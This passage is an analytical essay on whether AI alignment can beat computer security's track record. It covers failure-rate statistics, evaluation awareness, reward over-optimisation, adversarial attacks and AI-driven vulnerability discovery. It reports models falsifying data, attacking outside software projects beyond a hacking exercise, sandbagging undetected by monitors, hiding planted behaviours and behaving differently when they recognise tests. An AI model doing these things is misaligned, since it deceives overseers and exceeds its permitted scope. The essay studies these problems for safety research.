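Musser and colleagues also note that it is often unclear what counts as a flaw in an AI system. Someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may be attacking it or may be outdoors on a sunny day. This makes it hard in practice for a developer to correct a model, because gradient descent requires a score, and someone has to decide which answers should score badly.

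### The fault has to be noticed

Every successful correction described here started from a known fault. Wang and colleagues say that theirs was an easy case because other researchers had already discovered the misbehaviour, a set of questions reliably brought it out, and another model could detect it in the answers. Chen and colleagues write that their agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* likewise argues that having a model's weights is a reason for hope, but that there is a huge gap between having them and understanding what goes on inside, which research is closing slowly.

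Some evidence suggests that activations can give an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though their behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. A developer who monitored that feature could have cleaned up the data in time. However, they had found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, and a different fault might not involve it.

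Belrose and Pope are therefore right about a large class of problems. When developers can provoke a fault at will, they can usually reduce it with little effort and check the result on new examples, without understanding the cause. Security engineers can't do the same to human attackers, which is a good reason to expect alignment to go better than security's record suggests. The advantage shrinks when a fault appears only in circumstances nobody has tried, and how often that happens depends on how well developers can search for faults by running the model. It could even become a disadvantage if developers keep training until the model passes their tests, because they may then trust a model that still has faults the tests don't detect.

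## What sampling a model's behaviour can establish

Developers can search for unknown faults by running a model and observing what it does, far more times than anyone could test a person. A company can interview a job applicant a few times, and the applicant remembers each interview. A model normally starts a new conversation with no memory of the last one, so a developer can put it in the same situation 10,000 times, then change one word and repeat the test. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so results from one copy apply to the others.

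OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's strongest released model, shows how a large sample can reveal rare behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra an invented research job, and it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have an 84% chance of finding no falsification. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs.

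Software testers also use scale when they fuzz a program, feeding it millions of random or slightly altered inputs and waiting for it to crash. A crash is easy to recognise. Heartbleed did not crash the server, but a tool that checks every memory access would have raised an alarm as soon as a test message triggered the flaw. No such tool exists for bad advice. An answer that recommends slightly too much of a medicine looks much like a correct one, so a person or another model has to judge it.

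### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester examines n independent samples. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke, the tester solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n clean samples, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After a million clean samples, this limit is about 3 failures in a million, or 3,000 a day for a model used a billion times a day. The true number may be zero, but lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 billion clean samples, equal to three days of real use.

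OpenAI ran Astra on 54,218 simulated coding tasks and found no cases at its highest severity level, which covers harmful actions that are part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, at 95% confidence.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and resemble real use, and that the tester recognises every failure. Apollo saw no falsified data in 20,000 further runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. This result limits the rate to about 1 in 6,700 for those prompts, but it is weak evidence about other tasks. The limit also doesn't apply when people deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail, because they don't choose inputs at random.

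### Forecasting failures before they happen

Counting failures discards information, because a prompt that produced a harmless answer may still have had a considerable chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability for compliance is 0.001.

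They then asked how high this probability gets among the worst prompts as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n reaches. For large n, they expect a straight line:

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c × ln n + d

The constants c and d are fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose Q is 1 in 10,000 for 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 for 1,000 prompts. Then −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is three quarters of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 5.2 and then 3.9, so the forecast for Q is about 1 in 180 for 10,000 prompts and 1 in 49 for 100,000. A developer could therefore forecast harmful answers even if every answer in the test was harmless.

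Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances would be, using a sample of at most 1,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some were very far off. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

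The method did better on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as avoiding a shutdown, where its forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues warn that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in open-ended work. They also did not test what happens when real prompts differ in kind from the test prompts. This gap matters for hidden faults, such as a model writing insecure code only when the prompt mentions a certain year. Prompts without that year may give no hint of the problem, and the line fitted to them will be wrong.

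### Automated audits

No one can read a million answers, so developers use models to grade them and increasingly to write the tests as well. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes several such tools from 2025. Petri uses an "auditor" model that makes up a scenario, holds a long conversation with the model under test, and simulates the results when that model tries to use a tool. Bloom tests for a single kind of misbehaviour in more depth. Anthropic used another set of auditing agents on Claude Opus 4 before its release.

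The UK's AI Security Institute used a version of Petri to give Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked simulated outside software projects, for example by creating fake identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. A tester who had tried only the second wording could easily have thought the problem negligible. In separate tests, the institute found no sabotage of AI safety research.

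Audits can also miss failures, especially if a model hides them. The replies that Sheshadri and colleagues used to teach their models concealment avoided any hint of the planted behaviour and changed the subject where necessary. Missed failures weaken the statistics too. If a grader catches only a fraction s of failures, the limit after n clean samples rises to

p ≈ 3 / (s × n)

If a grader catches only one failure in ten, a million apparently clean samples rule out failure rates above 30 in a million, instead of above 3 in a million. The formula is only useful if someone knows s, the share of failures the grader catches, and for subtle failures usually nobody does. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the graders for that model came largely from its own family, so they may agree because they miss the same failures.

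Many graders also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour less often than earlier models' did. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that can tell tests from real use can behave differently in each, so its behaviour in test samples may not match its behaviour in real use.

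Models can often tell tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of both and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9–100% of runs from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

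A model might misbehave in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it had GPT-5.2's recognition rates, it would take at most 1.1% of tests to be real, so testers would see misbehaviour in at most about 1 run in 9,000. It would take 94.6% of real conversations to be real, so users would see misbehaviour in about 1 conversation in 106. Running more tests would not reveal the higher rate, because testers would only get a more precise estimate of the rate in tests.

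This is a worst case because GPT-5.2 was answering a direct question, and a model may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. Researchers therefore also count how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures come from different tests, so they don't show which model was more aware of being tested.

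Most safety reports from 2026 show high or rising rates of models mentioning that they are being evaluated. In Apollo's tests, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, given this and its short testing time, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Anthropic found significantly more such remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is an exception, finding that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most safety tests as in ordinary use.

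But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as the Beam report acknowledges. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 does not always say when it is aware of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that researchers could tell tests from real use by looking at the activations of the models it studied, though those models seldom mentioned the difference. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, a similar look inside the earlier Claude Mythos Preview suggested that in about 29% of transcripts it considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test.

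### How much awareness changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour. Anthropic likewise found only "modest behavioral effects" in Claude Opus 4.8, though it considers the trend worth watching.

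OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the set-up was easy to recognise and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of cases. OpenAI says this reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible, and accepts that the result doesn't show how Astra would act elsewhere. The objection seems to make the result weak evidence, but it doesn't show that Astra would have attacked the shortcut if it had thought the situation was real.

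Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises were simulated, and it may have attacked outside projects because it thought nobody would be hurt. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. It notes that in real incidents, other companies' models have wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before taking forbidden actions.

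### Tests built from real conversations

Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by taking them from real use. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the new model's behaviour after release. After the release, the same graders checked the forecast against real conversations.

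GPT-5.2 could hardly tell these tests from real use. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI risks* reports that the model labelled 5.12% of them as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. Among the kinds that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covered, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, while predictions based on those prompts were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed.

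The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues say their audit would have caught this new behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. But for GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error to differences between the test set-up and the real product, and estimate that without these the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

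Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because an unreleased model might do real damage if it acted on live systems. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' replies, using the original conversation and a copy of the code. In an early trial, a judge that had to tell a real run from a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. For Astra, the judge made this mistake 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so the comparison with it isn't exact, but Astra may have noticed something artificial. Old conversations can also contain clues. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies remained even after they replaced the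 last nine messages.

For common faults in ordinary use, these methods let developers forecast failure rates and check the forecasts after release, which security teams can rarely do. This is a good reason to be more hopeful about alignment than security's record suggests, as long as the model behaves in the tests as it does elsewhere. Sampling can easily miss rare faults. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and developers can't learn from old conversations what a model will do with abilities or tools that no earlier model had. Developers have to search for such failures deliberately.

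## How a stronger search for flaws changes the odds

A developer who samples a model's outputs learns how often it fails in situations like the sampled ones. Someone who searches for failures can find one much sooner than by sampling, and a stronger search finds rarer failures. Even when nobody is hostile, a training algorithm that looks for high-scoring answers will also find and reinforce answers that score well by mistake.

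A bridge builder needs one design that stands, whereas a secure design has to survive every attack. Arbital adds a qualification: the attacks that count are the ones the opponents are able to think of. If k is the strength of the searcher and reach(k) is the set of attacks it can find, the requirement is

there is a d such that, for every a in reach(k), d survives a

A stronger searcher can find more flaws, so a design that was secure last year can be insecure this year even if nobody has changed it. The track record of software security comes from contests between people. Using that record to forecast outcomes for AI assumes that searchers will stay at about human strength.

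### Random tries and guided tries

Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.999999^10,000) of seeing a failure. With 10 million tries, the chance is 99.995%.

Suppose there are a million inputs, one of which fails, and each try shows the tester which half of the remaining inputs contains the failing one. After 20 tries only one input is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If the developer makes failures a thousand times rarer, random testing takes a thousand times as long, but the halving search needs only ten more tries. A system's average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be when someone searches for its flaws.

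Real searches are rarely this efficient, because a try seldom reveals so much. The strength of a search depends on what each try reveals as well as on the number of tries, as with the password checker whose response times revealed one character at a time. Tries often reveal more about neural networks than about programs, because a network's internal scores usually change gradually and a searcher who can see them gets a hint that a failure is near. A program may work normally until it receives the input that breaks it.

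### Searching for a high score

Training is itself a search, usually for a high score on a proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as such a search gets stronger. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true scores. They had it compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they used best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers to each prompt and picking the one with the highest proxy score. They then looked up the true score of the answer they had picked.

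The larger n is, the further the chosen answers move from what the model would ordinarily write. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures this distance and is zero when the selection changes nothing. For best-of-n sampling, with natural logarithms, the formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell. This curve fitted the results well:

true score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

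Here α reflects how fast selection improves the answers at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors catch up. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | True score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

Beyond about 150 answers, more searching makes the chosen answer worse, even though its proxy score keeps rising. A formula from Gao and colleagues predicts that the highest-scoring of 24 million answers would be no better than one picked at random. No experiment went that far, but they chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

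Noise explains part of this. If the proxy score is the true score plus an independent random error, then picking the highest proxy score partly picks good answers and partly picks lucky ones. When both quantities follow a bell curve, the share of the proxy's gain that is real equals

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of error)

If the variances are equal, half the gain is real. This noise can shrink the gain but can't make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

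*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by calculating the effects of different kinds of proxy error. When the proxy scores the best answers wrongly, results look acceptable under a weak search but collapse under a stronger one. A strong search ends up among the top-scoring answers, so a proxy that scores almost every answer correctly can still be unsafe to optimise hard.

Better proxies help, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger stand-in for the human raters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were simply proportional to that, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. In a simplified mathematical setting, they also proved a limit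 that applies to any method of optimisation:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once KL exceeds the other term, searching harder can't raise the limit on what a search can gain, because the comparisons hold no more information about which answers are good. The formula doesn't limit how much a search can lose.

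Aouad and colleagues used no human ratings and chose among finished answers without training the model that wrote them. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training a model with reinforcement learning against a proxy that gave each answer a single score. The model over-optimised against the proxy within 200 steps. Updating the proxy corrected this, but the model over-optimised against each new version just as quickly. A proxy that had also learned from written feedback resisted over-optimisation considerably better.

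*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise cites evidence that repeatedly retraining the reward model slows the problem, but with diminishing returns. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fits such methods.

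No one in these experiments was trying to make anything fail, which supports Yudkowsky's view that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. But the experiments also suggest that developers have an advantage over people defending against attackers, because developers decide how hard to search, whereas a bank can't limit burglars to 150 attempts. However, developers need to know the true score to stop at the right moment, and Gao and colleagues knew it only because they designed their experiment to provide it.

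The effect of making the models themselves more capable is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and found that the larger one did not over-optimise more, but warned that this might change once a model can deliberately manipulate the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more pessimistic in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They describe mathematical conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe, but very competent pursuit of a fixed and slightly wrong objective ends in catastrophe. Under these conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless and that developers could usually correct the objective. Their result is therefore most relevant to an AI whose objective nobody can correct in time.

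### Nine thousand papers on image recognition

In a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a field with a long record of failure. Networks that recognise images can make absurd mistakes after changes too small for people to notice. One network correctly classified a photo as a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but classified an almost identical photo as guacamole with 99% confidence.

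The objective is simply to give the altered picture the same label as the original. Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on this in about ten years, and few of the defences they proposed lasted. Carlini wrote one paper after another showing that a published defence did not work. He demonstrated that one defence from a leading security conference seemed to work until he changed one character in its authors' own test, and the network's accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. The best defences improved steadily until about 2020 and then levelled off.

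Carlini was surprised because these flaws are so easy to find. People have to hunt for bugs in a compiled program one at a time, but researchers can search an image network for mistakes almost automatically. He said he could tell within two days whether a new defence for image networks worked, and that he knew of nobody who could do this for a language model. One reason is that no one has a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives bomb-making instructions and 0 otherwise. A listener suggested that text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that text offers far fewer variations, but said people might solve the problem without being able to tell. *Toward Meaningful Progress in Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* (2025) similarly warns that research on language models risks "treading water" without the clear objectives and standard tests of the earlier field.

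A defence can also look good because the search for flaws was poor. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) set up cases where an input causing a failure was known to exist, and the best automated searches for text inputs at the time still didn't find it. Surviving those searches was therefore weak evidence that a model was robust.

Carlini argued that a determined attacker is a good way to estimate the worst case, because if someone trying to make a model fail can't do it, chance won't do it either. This holds as long as the attacker searches well enough. But an attacker's success doesn't show that the model would fail by chance, because the attacker may find a failure that would never come up by accident. Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose a problem they could solve without first solving this one.

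### Robustness and good values

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that language models are vulnerable to attack for the same reason that they are useful. They can learn a new task from a prompt without any change to their weights, and an attacker can use this ability to undo the effects of safety training. If he is right, developers would have to give up some usefulness to get robustness. He also notes that longer prompts leave more room for attacks, and that an attacker can exploit conflicts between a model's goals of being helpful, honest and harmless. Even if each attempt has a negligible chance of success, an attacker who makes enough of them will almost certainly succeed.

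His evidence comes from 2023 models, and developers have since made such attacks harder. The reasoning about prompts still applies, but it shows only that usefulness and robustness are in tension, not how much usefulness a model would lose to reach a given level of robustness.

Millière's conclusion also depends on his definition of alignment, which covers only behaviour and includes resisting malicious users. By that definition, a model that someone can trick into misbehaving is not fully aligned. Pope would reply that robustness to attack is different from alignment. According to a reader's summary of *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he treats hostile users as a separate matter from whether training produces good values. Similarly, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should have a separate goal from alignment,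 which is to set hard limits on a model's behaviour that hold even when someone tries to get round them.

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a forum post, uses the history of broken safeguards to argue against the hope, shared by Belrose and Pope, that models readily absorb human values from their training data. This evidence is less clear than the title suggests, because a count of broken safeguards doesn't distinguish shallow values from misunderstanding. A model that gives way to a strange request may have misread the situation, as a kind shop assistant may when dealing with a con artist.

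Pope's distinction seems sound for a finished model's values, but less so for the systems that train and supervise a model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that even the most advanced machine learning systems are vulnerable to attack, which is a serious problem for many alignment proposals. Some of these use a "helper" model to judge the main one, so training rewards whatever the helper scores highly, even when the helper is wrong. The essay notes that the "adversary" in practice might be a relatively stupid optimization process such as gradient descent. If that process exploits the helper's flaws, the main model may learn the wrong values without anyone attacking it, as in the experiments on over-optimised proxies.

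### Opponents stronger than any person

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier distinguished cryptography that will stop your kid sister from reading your files from cryptography that will stop major governments. Arbital adds a third kind, security that would stop a superintelligence from getting what it wants, and calls it unobtainable. With enormous effort, defenders can make it so hard for a government to read someone's files over the internet that it has to send a burglar instead. But an opponent as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice might find a way in that nobody had thought of. It might also manipulate the people who read its messages, since human brains have no security guarantees. Even if someone built a system that could hold such an opponent, they would have trouble knowing that it could.

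Arbital's rule is therefore that developers shouldn't build an AI that looks for ways to do harm, even if they expect it to find none. The article proposes asking whether an AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, the developers have built the wrong AI, however good its safeguards are.

A correct proof, such as seL4's, holds against any attacker as long as its assumptions are true. A superhuman attacker would therefore look for a false assumption, perhaps about the hardware or the people who run the system. So "unobtainable" goes too far if it means that nothing can stop such an attacker.

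Some searches are also too long for anyone. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a billion billion of them per second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. A good cipher doesn't reveal whether a guess is close, so an attacker can't cut the search to 128 tries by ruling out half the remaining keys each time. This protection is less certain than a proof, because a superhuman mathematician might find a shortcut. Arbital notes that quantum computers are already known to make factoring large numbers much easier.

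Arbital describes an AI physically limited to outputting 20 bits at fixed times, which leaves it about a million possible messages. The article questions whether this would be enough, because a running computer also gives off electromagnetic waves, and after blocking those the designers may have forgotten something else.

Intelligence cannot make up for missing information either. If someone scrambles a message with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key, every message of that length fits the scrambled text equally well, so even a perfect reasoner can't tell which is right. Aouad and colleagues' limit on true reward is similar, because no optimiser can learn more from the comparisons than they contain.

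Few of these limits apply to a model's values. Proving that a model will behave acceptably requires a definition of acceptable behaviour. Cryptographers can make a key hard to find, but nobody knows how to make it equally hard to find a situation in which a given language model misbehaves. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used hard mathematical problems in a way that protected the person who had planted a backdoor. Physical limits apply to the computers and connections around a model.

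Withholding information helps developers a little more. They can keep the weights from outsiders, and can keep some tests out of training so that the model cannot adapt to them. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that a main model's ability to exploit its helper depends on whether it has only a rough idea of how the helper works, can also put questions to it, or has its weights and code. But the essay warns against relying on secrecy, because people have attacked many models without seeing inside them. Models are also getting better at recognising tests.

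A stronger searcher therefore most reduces the odds of preventing misuse and of containing a model that already has bad aims. For both, the record of human attackers is probably too encouraging. It has less effect on the odds of giving a model good aims, where the main danger is a training process that optimises too hard against a flawed judge. Developers can respond to that danger by improving the judge or stopping training sooner. They can also run the stronger search themselves before release, although this helps only if they can repair the flaws it finds.

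## AI systems searching real software for vulnerabilities

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to find previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which gave a natural test of how much the strength of a search matters. Firefox and the Linux kernel had already been through years of attacks, expert review and fuzzing, yet AI systems found hundreds of serious flaws in each. This suggests that earlier searches had missed many serious flaws that a stronger search could find.

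### How the search works

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to check them. It then produced either a report explaining how to reproduce a flaw or a statement that it had found none.

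The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. The researchers started with the highest-rated files and gave each copy of the model a different one, to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. At the end, another copy filtered out reports that were correct but unimportant. OpenAI's Aardvark, a system from October 2025, worked similarly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, it also proposed a repair for a person to review.

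Running the program matters because a model that only reads code raises too many false alarms. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had this trouble with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). A plausible but wrong report takes almost no effort to produce and a lot of an engineer's time to refute. A model that can run the program can also use a memory checker, the kind of tool that would have caught Heartbleed, and nobody has to judge whether the checker's alarms are justified. When Carlini and his colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found this way, all 112 were real. They concentrated on memory flaws partly because these are easy to confirm, so their results are weaker evidence about other kinds of flaw.

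### From one kernel flaw to hundreds

Early results were modest. Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that in 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested several models on a known kernel flaw. OpenAI's o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. During these trials o3 also found a previously unreported flaw. That August, DARPA held the final of a second contest, following its earlier Cyber Grand Challenge. AI systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs.

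Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that by February 2026, Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

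Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, found far more vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced in April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*, besides the 271 found with Mythos Preview, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 in other internal searches, about a third of those also with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview therefore accounted for almost three quarters of the total.

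Part of this jump came from Mozilla's effort in building a system to run many searches at once, and from the more than 100 people who contributed code. A test by Carlini and colleagues better isolates the model's contribution. They asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to write working exploits for the same set of repaired Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and Carlini's team attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

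Some of the flaws were very old. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, was 27 years old and let an outsider crash a computer running it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD found this flaw and produced several dozen other findings, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

FFmpeg, which decodes video for many online services, had a 16-year-old flaw. Its code numbered each slice of a picture, but also used one very large number to mean "no slice here". Real video has only a handful of slices per picture, so no slice ever reached that number, and years of fuzzing with random files didn't produce one that did. A careful reader of the code can notice the problem without finding a file that triggers it.

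In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* described an unreleased model's results on browsers and operating systems. Google issued tracking numbers for 62 flaws in Chrome and had fixed them by version 156, according to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel the same month. AI agents selected about 7% of the kernel's 40 million lines as most worth auditing, then found 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these and wrote working exploits for 948, each giving an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per exploit.

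The model was GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected customers in November. With the same search tool, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 exploits, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. Enter.co's *OpenAI* puts the cost of that July run at $513,690, or about $3,100 per exploit. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so other people had already found the remaining 360.

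Most of these figures come from companies that sell the models. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* compares Anthropic's account to a highlight reel, because it leaves out how often Mythos Preview wrongly flagged sound code before anyone filtered its output. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says OpenAI's report reads like marketing, but that the results still deserve attention.

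Users of the models have confirmed many of the results. Mozilla rated and repaired the Firefox flaws itself. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting in which an engineer asked whether Mythos lived up to the hype and a manager said yes. One slide showed that in April the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. The manager had no obvious reason to exaggerate to colleagues who had to fix the bugs.

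### Whether the defects run out

Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. Its developers had long accepted that they could not remove every flaw from Firefox, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for most people. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months looking for it, while defenders could not afford to search the whole browser that closely. If models make such searches cheap, defenders can search all of it.

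Any program of finite length has a finite number of flaws, so that part is true but not very informative. What matters is the number that the best available searcher could find, which changes from month to month:

flaws within reach next month = flaws within reach now − flaws repaired + flaws in new code + old flaws newly within reach

The last term covers flaws that were always in the code but could not be found until a better searcher appeared. Mozilla predicts that repairs will outpace the two additions.

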